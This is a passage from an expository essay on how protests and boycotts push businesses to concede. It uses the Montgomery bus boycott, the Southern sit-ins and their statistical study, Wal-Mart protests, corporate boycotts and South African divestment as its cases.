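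Sales figures suggest that the merchants got part of what they wanted from the settlement. According to the Federal Reserve, department store sales in greater Birmingham averaged 8 percent above the previous year in the four weeks from mid-June to early July, compared with about 16 percent in the district. That 8-point gap was close to the gap before the campaign. The Birmingham figure slightly overstates the recovery, because students were still boycotting the stores in June 1962.

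The recovery did not last, and by late July sales were again below the previous year's. They drew level in the week ending 10 August, but Federal Reserve figures show them falling further behind in each of the next four weeks, to 20 percent below in the week ending 7 September. Jacksonville's were up by 18 percent or more in each of those four weeks. White customers may have left as the lunch counters opened, as the merchants had feared. But the schools were desegregating at the same time, with white crowds protesting, and shoppers of both races had reason to avoid the city centre whatever the stores did.

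## Law as a barrier and law as cover

In Birmingham, Bull Connor could arrest any merchant who took down a "white only" sign, so acting together was not enough to protect the merchants. City governments had similar power over other businesses, and in Montgomery and Albany they used it to stop bus companies from giving in to boycotts. In 1964 Congress required businesses to desegregate, and many owners did so after refusing for years.

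### The Montgomery boycott from the company's side

Montgomery City Lines, owned by National City Lines of Chicago, ran Montgomery's buses under a city franchise. Black people made up 37 percent of the city's population in 1955 (Burns 1997, *Daybreak of Freedom*) but at least 70 percent of the company's riders (Kennedy 1989, *Martin Luther King's Constitution*).

The drivers often treated these customers badly. Passengers later testified that drivers had called them "apes" and worse. One man said a driver took his fare at the front door, sent him to the back door, and drove off before he got there. No statute required such treatment. In May 1954 the Women's Political Council, an organization of Black women, asked the company and the city to end practices like these and warned that a boycott might follow, but they conceded very little.

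The boycott began on 5 December 1955, the day of Rosa Parks's trial. Black leaders founded the Montgomery Improvement Association (MIA) to run it and made Martin Luther King its president. The MIA demanded polite drivers, Black drivers on mostly Black routes, and a new seating rule. Under that rule, Black riders would fill the bus from the back and white riders from the front, and nobody would have to give up a seat. The races would still have sat apart. *Rebellion in Montgomery*, another part of Randall Kennedy's article, points out that buses in Mobile, Alabama, already worked this way. King said repeatedly that the MIA was not asking for an end to segregation.

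Jack Crenshaw, the company's lawyer, turned down all three demands and insisted that the Mobile seating plan was illegal. Alabama required bus companies to provide "equal but separate accommodations" on each vehicle, and Montgomery's code had almost the same wording. Walton (1956), in *The Walking City, A History of the Montgomery Boycott*, adds that the code also gave drivers police powers to enforce it. But neither law expressly ruled out the Mobile plan. Crenshaw also objected that Black residents would boast of a victory over white people.

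At this stage the law was partly an excuse. It did not stop the company from disciplining rude drivers or hiring Black ones, but the company refused to do either. At least one of the three city commissioners seems to have favoured a compromise on seating, but Crenshaw's reading of the code strengthened the hardliners. With a different lawyer, the company might have settled in the first few weeks and conceded much less than it eventually did.

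### What the boycott cost the company

In the boycott's first week, King told the Baltimore Afro-American (1955) that the bus company was losing $3,000 a day in fares. This estimate came from the boycott's leaders rather than the company's accounts, but it is plausible. Black taxi drivers who matched the bus fare charged ten cents, so $3,000 would mean 30,000 missing rides a day, and about 40,000 Black residents were staying off the buses.

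On 10 December the company withdrew its buses from most Black districts. This must have saved fuel and wages, but it may also have prolonged the boycott. Walton describes boycotters who were wet, tired of walking and ready to give up. Once the buses had gone, they couldn't ride even if they wanted to, and Walton thought nothing had yet done more to unite the movement.

The King Institute's *Montgomery City Lines faces shutdown; fare increase approved* reports that Montgomery City Lines told the city commission on 3 January 1956 that it was losing as much as 22 cents a mile and would have to close unless fares doubled. The commission approved an increase the next day. If 70 percent of riders were Black and nine tenths of them stayed away, only 37 of every 100 passengers remained. Even a doubled fare would have brought in only 74 percent of the old revenue, assuming all 37 kept riding. The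 New Pittsburgh Courier reported that by mid-January four fifths of the buses were in garages and the Chicago owners were threatening to leave.

The city also tried to weaken the boycott. When Black taxi companies carried boycotters at the bus fare, the police began enforcing a minimum taxi fare, according to *Lending a Hand* (Ferleger and Lavallee 2017). The boycotters replaced the taxis with car pools, and police ticketed the car pool drivers in unprecedented numbers, with help from deputized bus drivers who had lost their work. The commission also refused to let Black residents run their own bus line, which protected the company from a rival that might have permanently taken most of its passengers.

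### The company tries to give in

By April the company's president was saying, "We would be tickled if the law were changed." On 23 April the company told its drivers to stop enforcing segregation.

Montgomery City Lines said it had no choice, arguing that any Black passenger could now sue it. In *Flemming*, a Black woman was suing a South Carolina bus company for damages. A federal appeals court had ruled in that case against bus segregation in the state, and the Supreme Court had just dismissed the South Carolina company's appeal. A dismissal need not settle the underlying question, but many people took this one as a ruling against bus segregation everywhere. Even the King Institute's *Supreme Court affirms Flemming; King states boycott will continue* describes it that way.

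Randall Kennedy doubts this fear was realistic, because all-white juries would have been unlikely to award such damages. He suggests the company may have been looking for a way to give in without losing face. If so, it was trying to use a federal ruling as cover against a local law.

It did not work. The News-Press reported that a journalist who checked the buses the next day saw every Black rider still sitting at the back. B. W. Franklin, a vice-president of National City Lines, promised to stand behind any driver arrested for allowing mixed seating. Clyde Sellers, the police commissioner, said the police would arrest such drivers and their passengers. He and the mayor, W. A. Gayle, hinted that they might revoke the company's franchise, according to the King Institute's *Refusal to enforce segregation may jeopardize Montgomery City Lines*. The city sued on 1 May, and on 9 May a state judge,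 Walter B. Jones, ordered the company to resume enforcing segregation. The company said it would comply.

If a city is certain to revoke a company's franchise for conceding, no boycott can make conceding cheaper than holding out. A boycott can cost the company at most the whole value of its business, because the owners can always close, and losing the franchise costs the same amount. Suppose a bus line is worth 1,000,000 and a boycott would destroy 900,000 of that. The company would do better to concede if it thought the chance of revocation was below 90 percent, and to hold out if it thought the chance was higher.

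In April, National City Lines evidently thought the risk was worth taking. The city may have been reluctant to revoke the franchise, since white residents used the buses too. The injunction served the city better than revocation because it kept the company running while preventing it from conceding.

The boycott went on for more than seven months after Judge Jones's order, and the company could no longer end its losses. The boycott did little harm to the commissioners. They had joined the Citizens' Council, and few of the boycotters could vote against them. Randall Kennedy compares the boycott on this point to a secondary boycott, in which a group pressures a neutral business to influence someone else. He rejects the comparison overall because the company could have granted the demands for courtesy and Black drivers at any time.

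### How the boycott ended

On 1 February 1956, Fred Gray, the MIA's lawyer, filed a federal suit on behalf of several Black women whom drivers or police had ordered to obey the segregation laws. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Browder v. Gayle (1956)* lists the bus company among the defendants, along with the mayor and other officials. Within three months, the company was openly hoping for the result the plaintiffs sought.

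The judges in *Browder v. Gayle* (1956) held that drivers enforcing segregation "clearly are officers of the State", although the drivers denied that they acted for the government. On 5 June the judges ruled by two to one that the segregation laws were unconstitutional, but they suspended the ruling while the city appealed.

On 13 November the Supreme Court upheld the ruling against bus segregation. On the same day a state judge banned the MIA's car pools, and Randall Kennedy thinks the boycott probably could not have lasted much longer without them. Had the Court not ruled, the company might soon have recovered its passengers without conceding anything. Gayle and the other commissioners kept the buses segregated until the Court's official order reached them on 20 December, and the boycott ended the next day, after 382 days.

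Historians have argued over whether the boycott or the lawsuit desegregated the buses. Coleman, Nee and Rubinowitz (2005), in *Social Movements and Social‐Change Litigation*, argue that the two shaped each other. The disruption and concession costs partly support this view. By April the boycott had made the company willing to desegregate, and the Supreme Court removed the city's power to prevent it.

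Lawsuits integrated buses in many cities of the outer South without a boycott, and one might have been enough in Montgomery too. The Montgomery Improvement Association (MIA) had put off suing because its leaders expected a compromise and because suing over segregation was more provocative there in 1955 than staying off the buses. By refusing the MIA's mild demands, the company and the city helped change the leaders' minds and ended up having to make a larger concession.

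### Albany, Georgia

The ruling in *Browder v. Gayle* did not stop officials elsewhere from blocking a bus company. In January 1962 the police in Albany, Georgia, arrested Ola Mae Quarterman, a Black student who would not move to the back of a bus. They charged her with using vulgar language because she had told the driver she had paid her "damn" fare.

Black residents stopped riding the buses, and the company soon offered to desegregate its seats and hire a Black driver. The Albany Movement, the coalition behind the protests, wanted the city commission to promise in writing that it would not interfere. This was reasonable, since the police had just shown they could arrest a rider without mentioning segregation. The commission refused, and the company stopped running its buses.

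In Luders's grid, the company was an accommodator because it would have lost little by conceding and was losing its whole business by holding out. It conceded as predicted, but the concession had no effect because the commission had final authority. The boycott hurt the commissioners a little by leaving their city without buses, but they evidently preferred that to backing down publicly.

### From local protest to a federal bill

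For several years the federal government dealt with each local crisis, such as Albany's, separately. Andrews and Gaby ask why President Kennedy abandoned this approach in 1963. In February of that year he told Congress that equality was morally right, but he proposed only modest measures. On 11 June he asked for a law giving all Americans the right to be served in hotels, restaurants, theatres and shops.

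Between those dates, protest had spread to more cities than the Justice Department could handle by sending officials to calm local disputes, as it had in Birmingham, Albany and other places. That spring the department began keeping systematic records. It counted 978 demonstrations between 20 May and 8 August, the great majority of them targeting public accommodations. By the end of the year the count since mid-May had passed 2,000, in 315 cities and 40 states.

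The administration first tried persuasion. Between 29 May and 12 July, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, organized eleven meetings with people who might influence events, including governors, clergy, lawyers and trade unionists. About a hundred owners of hotels, restaurants and theatres attended the meeting on 4 June, as did the president and vice-president. Louis Oberdorfer, an assistant attorney general, had prepared the argument for it. He wrote that protest was inevitable and that owners could either desegregate peacefully or wait for "demonstrations, violence, tension, and pressure". He was asking them to raise their estimates of the disruption cost before any student arrived. He also called the protesters' demands legitimate.

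On 11 July, Attorney General Robert Kennedy spoke to the Business Council, a group of leading executives. Its head, Frederick Kappel of the telephone company AT&T, wrote to the members afterwards that Kennedy thought a federal law was necessary because, although many businesses had desegregated, enough still refused Black customers to "keep the pot boiling".

Executives who had already desegregated their businesses had good reason to support a law requiring the rest to do the same. If some restaurants in a town held out, demonstrations would continue and shoppers would keep avoiding the whole downtown, including the stores that had desegregated. Those stores had paid their concession cost but were still bearing part of the disruption cost. A law that covered the remaining restaurants would relieve them at no further cost.

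Officials asked businesses to desegregate voluntarily in the same month that they asked Congress for a law requiring it. They reasoned that Congress might not pass the law, that any progress would reduce tension in the meantime, and that businesses that moved early would show others it could be done. At the end of 1963 the department reported progress in 69 percent of Southern cities and none in the other 31 percent. It credited its meetings with the progress and cited the remaining cities as proof that the country needed a law. Both figures supported the department's position, and "progress" could mean very little in a given city. The 31 percent figure is probably more reliable, since the department had less reason to overstate its failures than its successes.

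Many historians credit the bill mostly to the Birmingham campaign. Fred Shuttlesworth, one of its leaders, said in 1964 that without Birmingham the bill would not have been before Congress. Andrews and Gaby think the number and persistence of protests mattered more than any single event. In their account, officials accepted the political risk of a strong bill because they came to see the movement as widespread, lasting, disruptive and justified.

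The officials' memos support that account, but they cannot separate Birmingham's effect from that of the other protests. The department's count began on 20 May, ten days after the Birmingham settlement, and some of the protests it recorded may have broken out because people had seen the Birmingham protesters succeed. Andrews and Gaby also say they do not explain how the bill got through Congress, where Lyndon Johnson's skill and the reaction to Kennedy's assassination were important.

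For Luders's argument, how protest led to legal change matters more than how much credit it deserves. In 1956 the MIA could pressure a bus company but had little influence over the city commission that controlled it. In 1963 protesters pressured lunch counters and cinemas in hundreds of towns, and the disorder became a problem for the national government, which could overrule every city commission in the South.

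### Having no choice

President Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act on 2 July 1964. Title II, on public accommodations, covered hotels, restaurants, lunch counters, petrol stations, theatres and stadiums. It exempted private clubs and small lodging houses whose owners lived on the premises. It also overrode state and city laws that required segregation, so local officials could no longer force a restaurant to segregate, as Montgomery had done with its bus company.

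Once the Civil Rights Act passed, an owner could tell angry white customers that the decision to desegregate was not his. Fayetteville, North Carolina, shows why this could matter. In 1963 its mayor, Wilbur Clark, favoured desegregation but would not force it on businesses, and said each owner should decide. An owner who agreed with him would then have had to explain himself to his white customers. Most of the city's restaurants and hotels had desegregated by October, after more than a thousand people marched and police used tear gas. The local restaurant association did not support the Act but agreed to obey it when it passed, and several more institutions in the city desegregated.

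A binding rule is also a stronger remedy for the fear of going first than a promise among merchants. The table uses the two invented stores discussed earlier, in the version where each owner gained by breaking a promise, so no promise could hold. It adds a legal penalty of 5,000 for holding out.

| If the rival store... | Owner's loss if he concedes | Loss if he holds out, with no law | Loss if he holds out, with a penalty of 5,000 |
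|---|---|---|---|
| concedes | 2,600 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| holds out | 10,400 | 6,000 | 11,000 |

With the penalty, each owner loses less by conceding, no matter what his rival does, so he does not need to trust anyone. Any penalty above 4,400 would have this effect.

Title II did not impose such a penalty, at least at first. Customers who sued could win a court order and perhaps their lawyers' fees, but not damages. An owner who wanted to keep his business segregated could wait for someone to sue him and risk little until he disobeyed a judge. If owners had cared only about the penalty, most would probably have waited.

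The excuse may account for the difference. Much of the 10,400 loss from conceding alone came from a segregationist boycott that doubled the loss of white trade. If segregationists do not punish an owner for obeying Congress, that loss falls to 5,200, which is less than the 6,000 he loses by holding out beside a rival who also holds out. A penalty of only a little more than 600 would then make conceding the better choice in both rows. A weak law can therefore succeed if people accept it as an excuse. Some owners must also have obeyed simply because it was the law.

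Segregationists did not always accept the law as an excuse for desegregating. The Ku Klux Klan picketed James Brock's motel in St. Augustine even though he had desegregated it only after the Civil Rights Act became law.

### Business support, compliance and lawsuits

Business organizations were more willing to recommend desegregation than to ask for a law. In June 1963 Edwin Neilan, the president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wrote to all its members urging them to desegregate, and the National Restaurant Association made a similar appeal to its members. Neither organization endorsed Kennedy's bill in these letters. The national chains that dropped their opposition to a federal law went further, but by then they had little to lose from it, and it would bind local competitors that had not yet desegregated.

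Ferleger and Lavallee cite the historian David Chappell, who found that white owners of small businesses in Montgomery resisted desegregation most rigidly because they feared losing white customers. Larger firms worried about their national reputation and were more willing to change.

Businesses in many cities complied quickly with the Civil Rights Act, including in some where its opponents were strong. In Jackson, Mississippi, a stronghold of the Citizens' Councils, the Chamber of Commerce advised businesses to obey the Act while the courts considered it, and several leading hotels accepted Black guests within days. The Robert E. Lee Hotel closed instead. The hotels that complied had not changed their minds about segregation in a week, but the Act let them all accept Black guests at once and blame the federal government for it.

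Moreton Rolleston, a lawyer who owned the Heart of Atlanta Motel, sued within hours of the signing of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. He argued that Congress had no power over a local motel, that the Act took his property without compensation, and that making him serve people against his will was involuntary servitude. The 216-room motel stood near two interstate highways, advertised nationally, and drew about three quarters of its guests from outside Georgia, so the government could easily show that it affected interstate commerce. On 14 December 1964 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him.

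Justice Tom Clark, who wrote the opinion, doubted that the motel would lose money in the long run, because businesses had not done so where all public accommodations had desegregated. He added that a loss would not matter legally. Rolleston may have cared more about his right to choose his guests than about his income. If so, a forecast of steady profits would not have persuaded him, but a court order could still change what he did.

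On the same day, the Court decided the case of Ollie's Barbecue, a family restaurant in Birmingham that sold takeaway food to Black customers but would not seat them. In September the restaurant had won an order that stopped the government from enforcing the Act against it. The lower court had accepted that the restaurant would lose a substantial amount of business if it had to serve Black diners. For three months, white customers who disliked the new law had a restaurant where it did not apply, and the lower court's forecast may well have been correct during that time. The Supreme Court lifted the order, and the restaurant began seating Black customers.

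## What the statistics show

The campaigns in Greensboro, Nashville, Montgomery and Birmingham are well documented partly because they were famous, so they may not be typical. Luders acknowledged that case studies are less useful for judging how robust the link is between a target's costs and its response, and his book also examines patterns across the region. Biggs and Andrews's comparison of 334 cities is the most thorough test of the sit-ins themselves.

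### Sit-ins and desegregation in 334 cities

Biggs and Andrews studied every city with at least 10,000 people and 1,000 non-white residents in the eleven former Confederate states, Maryland, Kentucky and West Virginia. For each city, they recorded whether students had held a sit-in between 1 February and 14 April 1960. They used CORE's lists to identify cities where drugstores, variety stores or department stores had opened their lunch counters to Black customers. As a check, they repeated the analysis with a list from the Southern Regional Council, which agreed with CORE's on 92 percent of the cities.

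By mid-April students had held sit-ins in 66 of the cities, and by the end of 1961 CORE listed 90 cities as desegregated. A footnote in the study lets readers connect the two counts.

| | Cities | Desegregated by 16 August 1960 | Desegregated by 19 December 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit-in by mid-April 1960 | 66 | 24 (36%) | 41 (62%) |
| No sit-in by mid-April 1960 | 268 | 19 (7%) | 49 (18%) |

Cities with an early sit-in were more than three times as likely to desegregate. But more than half of the cities that desegregated had not had an early sit-in. Some of them must have had later protests, which the study did not count.

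These percentages do not rule out that the cities with sit-ins would have desegregated anyway. Sit-ins were more likely in cities with many Black college students and few votes for strict segregationists. Biggs and Andrews therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how much one factor matters when the others are the same.

The method uses odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the table, 41 cities with early sit-ins had desegregated by the end of 1961 and 25 had not, so their odds were 41 to 25, or 1.64. The odds for the other cities were 49 to 219, or 0.22. The odds of desegregation were therefore about 7.3 times as high in cities with early sit-ins.

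The equation was

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + cS + dT

Here p is a city's probability of desegregating, and the Xs are its characteristics, such as its NAACP membership or the average income of its Black residents. S is 1 if the city had a sit-in and 0 if it did not, and T measures sit-ins in other cities. The values of a, b, c and d are the ones that best fit the data from the 334 cities. A sit-in multiplies a city's odds of desegregating by e raised to the power c.

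That number was 4.97 for desegregation by December 1960 and 4.79 by December 1961. With the Southern Regional Council's list, it was 6.94. The controls therefore explained part of the raw gap, but most of it remained.

Multiplying the odds by five multiplies the probability by less than five, and by nearly five only when the probability is very small. For example, a city with a 10 percent chance of desegregating without a sit-in has odds of 10/90, or 0.111. Multiplying those odds by 4.97 gives 0.552, which is a probability of 0.552 / 1.552, or about 36 percent.

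| Chance without a sit-in | Odds | Odds × 4.97 | Chance with a sit-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.050 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.552 | 36% |
| 25% | 0.333 | 1.657 | 62% |
| 50% | 1.000 | 4.970 | 83% |
| 90% | 9.000 | 44.730 | 98% |

A sit-in made the most difference in cities where owners were otherwise about as likely to give in as not. We would expect this if owners were comparing the cost of disruption with the cost of conceding, since a few hundred dollars of lost sales changes the decision only when the two are fairly close. But this is weak evidence, because a logistic regression produces the same pattern whatever the owners were thinking.

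The fivefold estimate is also too imprecise to rely on, although sit-ins very likely made some difference. The study's standard error implies that a sit-in could plausibly have multiplied the odds by anything from about 1.5 to 16. For the city with a 10 percent chance, the chance with a sit-in might be anywhere from 15 to 64 percent.

### How well the result holds up

Biggs and Andrews tested their result in several ways. They first compared cities only with others in the same state, so that differences between states, such as Virginia and Mississippi, could not affect the estimate. A sit-in still multiplied the odds by 4.3 on CORE's lists and 7.7 on the Southern Regional Council's. They also reran the analysis 334 times, leaving out a different city each time, and the effect remained statistically significant.

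Then they dropped each control in turn. When they left out the share of Black workers in skilled and semi-skilled manual jobs, the sit-in's effect by December 1960 fell to 2.8 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. They had no explanation for why that share should matter, so it is a little worrying that the estimate depends on it.

Biggs and Andrews stopped counting sit-ins in mid-April because, in their account, no Southern city had yet desegregated its lunch counters. But the Texas cities that Morland visited had already done so, San Antonio in March and Galveston on 5 April. Galveston's sit-ins still came before its desegregation, and a handful of cities among 334 is unlikely to change the results much.

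Sit-ins elsewhere seemed to matter too. Biggs and Andrews counted the other cities with sit-ins, weighting each by one divided by the square root of its distance in miles, so a sit-in 100 miles away counted 0.1 and one 400 miles away 0.05. Each extra sit-in 100 miles away raised a city's odds of desegregating by the end of 1960 by about 18 percent. The effect was no longer significant when they compared cities within the same state, so it may partly reflect other differences between states.

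Desegregation itself also spread from city to city. Of the 90 cities, 43 desegregated between May and mid-August 1960, and only 12 after early December. Between those dates and up to April 1961, a city was more likely to desegregate if its neighbours already had, even among cities in the same state. A city in the position of Covington, Kentucky, which had more desegregated neighbours, would have desegregated at four times the rate of one in Tallahassee's position. By the summer of 1961 this effect had disappeared.

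Luders's argument could explain the spread in several ways. News from a nearby town that white customers had not left would lower an owner's concession cost, while news of the sit-ins there would raise the disruption cost he expected. Conformers would have followed the new custom. The data cannot separate these possibilities. Biggs and Andrews suggested that case studies of cities without protest would be especially useful, and noted that scholars of social movements have ignored those cities.

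### Which results fit the two costs

Biggs and Andrews used characteristics of cities that should have raised or lowered either the disruption cost or the concession cost. They measured neither cost directly, and they had no sales figures or record of what owners expected.

The results on opponents support Luders most clearly. A city's odds of desegregating by the end of 1960 were about five sixths lower if its county had a white racial organization, such as a Citizens' Council. A sit-in multiplied the odds by 4.97 and a segregationist organization multiplied them by 0.17, so the two almost cancelled out, and a city with both had about 0.84 times the odds of an otherwise identical city with neither. For desegregation by the end of 1961, the odds were three quarters lower with such an organization. On the Southern Regional Council's list, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically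 clear.

The odds of concession in 1960 were also three quarters lower where strict segregationist candidates won 98 percent of the vote than where they won 58 percent, though this effect, too, faded in 1961. Both results fit the idea that owners feared punishment for conceding, but they would also fit if owners in such places were more committed to segregation themselves, or if the police there were harsher.

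The effect of Black purchasing power suggests that disruption costs mattered, since a boycott by customers with more money should hurt more. Raising the total annual income of a city's Black residents from $4 million to $22 million almost quintupled the odds of desegregation by the end of 1961. But the threat to a store depends on the share of its trade that it could lose, and $4 million in a small town may be a larger share than $22 million in a big city. The percentage of residents who were Black, which comes closer to measuring that share, had no clear effect. It may have had opposing effects, since a larger Black population also tended to go with fiercer white resistance.

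NAACP membership also had a clear effect. The odds of a concession were almost four times as high in a city with 354 members as in a city with 22. Membership had not made sit-ins more likely, however. Biggs and Andrews concluded that activist groups like CORE spread protest, while established membership organizations won the concessions, usually by negotiating. A large local branch may also have persuaded owners that a boycott would last.

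Other results do not clearly fit. Luders thought branches of national companies were especially exposed, and Biggs and Andrews expected cities with closer ties to the national economy to desegregate more often. They measured those ties by the share of workers in factories owned by the thousand largest industrial corporations, and that share made no clear difference. I doubt that this counts much against Luders, because factory ownership is a poor guide to a town's chain stores, such as Woolworth. Biggs and Andrews checked city directories in North Carolina and found that every city there had several lunch counters, including some in chain stores.

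The share of workers in shops, restaurants and bars should also have mattered, since those were the businesses that protest could hurt. It had no clear effect in CORE's lists. In the Southern Regional Council's list, an increase from 14.5 to 18.1 percent almost tripled the odds, an effect Biggs and Andrews called implausibly large.

Biggs and Andrews were cautious about generalizing. Their measure of protest counts four students on one afternoon the same as hundreds over ten weeks. Their measure of success, like the Justice Department's count, requires only one desegregated counter in a city. The sit-ins also had three advantages that other movements may lack. They targeted businesses instead of governments, the stores were downtown and depended partly on Black customers, and the protests came in a wave across the region. Biggs and Andrews expected protest to achieve less where few people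 see it or where the target does not depend on the movement's supporters, and thought isolated campaigns might not create the same pressure.

### Wal-Mart's proposed stores

Ingram, Yue and Rao (2010), in *Trouble in Store*, found that protests against new Wal-Mart stores often succeeded, even though residents could seldom hurt the company directly. Wal-Mart had no store in their town to boycott, and a petition cost it nothing. Between 1998 and 2005 the company proposed 1,599 new stores in the United States and met protests against 563 of them. It opened 35 percent of the stores that people protested against and about 81 percent of the rest.

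Protesters do not choose towns at random, so Ingram and colleagues weighted each proposal based on how likely the town was to protest, which made proposals with and without protests more comparable. They estimated that a protest reduced a store's chance of opening by 64 percent.

Some formal models of protest imply that protests should be rare. If both sides know who would win, a company that would lose concedes before anyone protests, and residents who would lose stay at home, so protests happen only when someone miscalculates. But residents protested against 35 percent of Wal-Mart's proposals, and Ingram and colleagues argue that neither side knew in advance what would happen. After a victory in Newport News, Virginia, one resident told the press, "I can't believe we won." Even with hindsight, the researchers' statistical model correctly identified only 192 of the 563 protests.

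They concluded that Wal-Mart used its proposals to find out whether a town would protest. A proposal cost about $150,000, mostly for studies of noise, traffic and the environment, whereas a store could cost more than $10 million. If a town protested, the company could withdraw cheaply and try somewhere else.

An invented example shows how a harmless protest could change a retailer's decision. The retailer expects to earn 10 million from a new store but would lose 25 million if the town fought it for years, as one town in five would. Before the retailer proposes the store, its expected loss is a fifth of 25 million, or 5 million, so the store looks worth building.

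Now suppose that 80 percent of the determined towns protest as soon as they hear of the proposal, and 20 percent of the others do. In 100 towns, 16 of the 20 determined ones protest, and so do 16 of the other 80. Half of the protesting towns are therefore determined, and the expected loss in each rises to 12.5 million, so the retailer withdraws even though the protest itself has cost it nothing.

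The example works only if protest is harder for towns that will not keep it up. If every town were equally likely to protest, the retailer would learn nothing from a protest and would build. This is why Ingram and colleagues stress that protest takes effort to organize.

Several of their results fit this account. Petitions, public hearings and lawsuits worked about equally well, which makes sense if any of them showed that a town could organize. Protests led by an organization reduced a store's chance of opening by a further 23 percent. Protests worked better in states where another town had already limited the size of shops. Wal-Mart was less likely to open a store near towns whose residents had defeated it, even if nobody protested there.

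The cost of conceding also mattered. Wal-Mart was more likely to open a store despite protests when the site was far from its existing stores, because a store near another Wal-Mart would take some of that store's customers. Giving in might also have encouraged other towns to protest, but the national press reported only 13 of the withdrawals. Ingram and colleagues thought a long public fight would have been more dangerous, because it could have united local opponents into a national movement.

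The evidence for this account is not clear-cut. The study counted lawsuits and campaigns for zoning limits as protest, and these can stop a store directly as well as warn the company. It also recorded only whether a store opened, so some of the 65 percent may be stores that officials rejected. Newspapers may also have missed proposals that Wal-Mart dropped without any protest, which would make protest look more effective than it was.

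The sit-ins differed because Woolworth already had a store in Greensboro and could not simply move to a friendlier town. But a protest in one place could still warn businesses elsewhere, as it did for the San Antonio managers who desegregated after hearing about another company's losses. Biggs and Andrews cite a study of French coal miners in which even failed strikes sometimes raised wages in the surrounding area, presumably because other employers feared being next.

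### Boycotts of large companies

The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American corporations in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). He found that companies conceded more often when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and that this effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined. In a later count, he found that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession, but that count excludes the many boycotts that never become prominent.

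Boycotts seem to affect share prices more than sales. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King found that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue. His data covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies between 1990 and 2005, all reported by at least one of five national newspapers. The Kellogg School of Management reports that a target's share price fell by an average of half a percent after the announcement, and by 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. A company worth $10 billion would lose $70 million on one such day.

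Share prices are the closest these studies come to measuring expected cost, because they reflect investors' guesses about how the boycott will affect future profits. But they do not isolate the disruption cost, because investors who expect the company to give in will also price in what they think conceding will cost.

*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011) found that the features of the boycotted company explained the initial fall in its share price better than the features of the movement did. Large companies were more vulnerable, and companies with spare resources were less vulnerable. This supports Luders's decision to look at targets first. Public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought more news coverage but had no effect on the share price. If investors had seen a demonstration as a sign of larger losses to come, as Wal-Mart apparently did, the price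 should have fallen.

The demand mattered as well as the coverage. In May 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition, a civil rights organization, boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota badge set in his tooth. Toyota soon withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35 percent increase in its spending with minority-owned businesses. Dropping one advertisement cost Toyota little, so even a modest threat to its reputation could outweigh that cost.

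A company can also try to reduce the damage without granting the demand. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television programmes the group considered indecent, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) studied 221 boycotts and found that companies publicized their good deeds significantly more after becoming targets. Ingram and colleagues expected Wal-Mart to give more to local causes, such as children's baseball leagues, when it opened a store despite protests.

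Coverage may not cause concessions as directly as these results suggest. Newspapers may prefer to write about boycotts that already look likely to win, and a concession is itself news. King has also wondered whether the threat from boycotts is weakening. With activists on both the left and the right now targeting companies, he suggested that a firm might do better to wait, since a boycott could quickly drop out of the news.

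## Leaving South Africa: multinationals and the anti-apartheid movement

Apartheid, an Afrikaans word for "separateness", was the official policy of South Africa's white minority government from 1948. Opponents abroad had little influence over that government, so many of them pressed foreign companies to leave the country. They also pressed universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in companies that stayed, a tactic that became known as divestment. A company that left had to give up its South African business, whereas a store could desegregate its lunch counter and keep operating.

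### What leaving would cost

Most companies had little to give up. A campaign history on South African History Online puts direct American investment at about $2.8 billion, spread over several hundred corporations. Split equally among 300, that would be a little over $9 million each, a small sum for most multinationals. American banks had another $3.6 billion in loans to South African borrowers, and they could leave more easily than anyone, simply by refusing to renew loans as they fell due.

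A mine or a refinery was harder to abandon because its owner could not ship it home and few South African buyers could afford it. Mobil, the largest American investor, had more than $425 million of assets there, according to Multinational Monitor's *Mobil's Logic* (1980). Yet even Mobil did not depend on South Africa. The Los Angeles Times' *Mobil Selling Its South Africa Units for $155 Million* reports that it expected a profit of $10 million there in 1989, about half a percent of the $2.1 billion the whole company had earned the year before.

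Two British banks had much larger stakes. GlobalCapital's *Old Money* estimates that Africa brought Barclays 10 to 20 percent of its profits from the 1920s to the 1970s, and South Africa accounted for about half the business of its overseas arm. In 1986, Standard Chartered had 12 percent of its assets and more than half of its 2,000 branches in South Africa.

Stores in Birmingham, Alabama, had lowered their concession costs by giving in together, but leaving South Africa at the same time as others probably raised those costs for multinationals. In the four years to April 1989, more than 170 American companies withdrew, and most sold cheaply to South African businesses, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). With so many companies anxious to sell, buyers probably did not need to offer much.

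### What staying would cost

Consumer boycotts could hurt only companies that sold to the public abroad. Activists could bring shareholder resolutions at any listed company, but these mostly embarrassed directors. At Mobil's annual meeting in 1980, critics got the board to defend its sales of oil to the South African army and police, but the sales continued.

City governments could press companies harder by refusing contracts to those active in South Africa, a policy called selective purchasing. According to Multinational Monitor's *Keeping the Profit in Apartheid* (1987), 70 American cities had taken some action on banking or divestment, and 32 of them had also adopted selective purchasing. Kaempfer, Lehman and Lowenberg (1987), in *Divestment, investment sanctions, and disinvestment*, doubted that share sales hurt companies but thought selective purchasing did. Their example was Salomon,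 a Wall Street firm that left South Africa partly because it risked losing the business of selling cities' bonds.

Suppose a company earns $1 million a year in South Africa and sells $100 million of office machines a year to American cities, keeping 5 percent as profit. If cities that account for a fifth of those sales ban the company from their contracts, it loses $1 million a year in profit, as much as it earns in South Africa. The same bans would not affect a mining company that sells nothing to cities.

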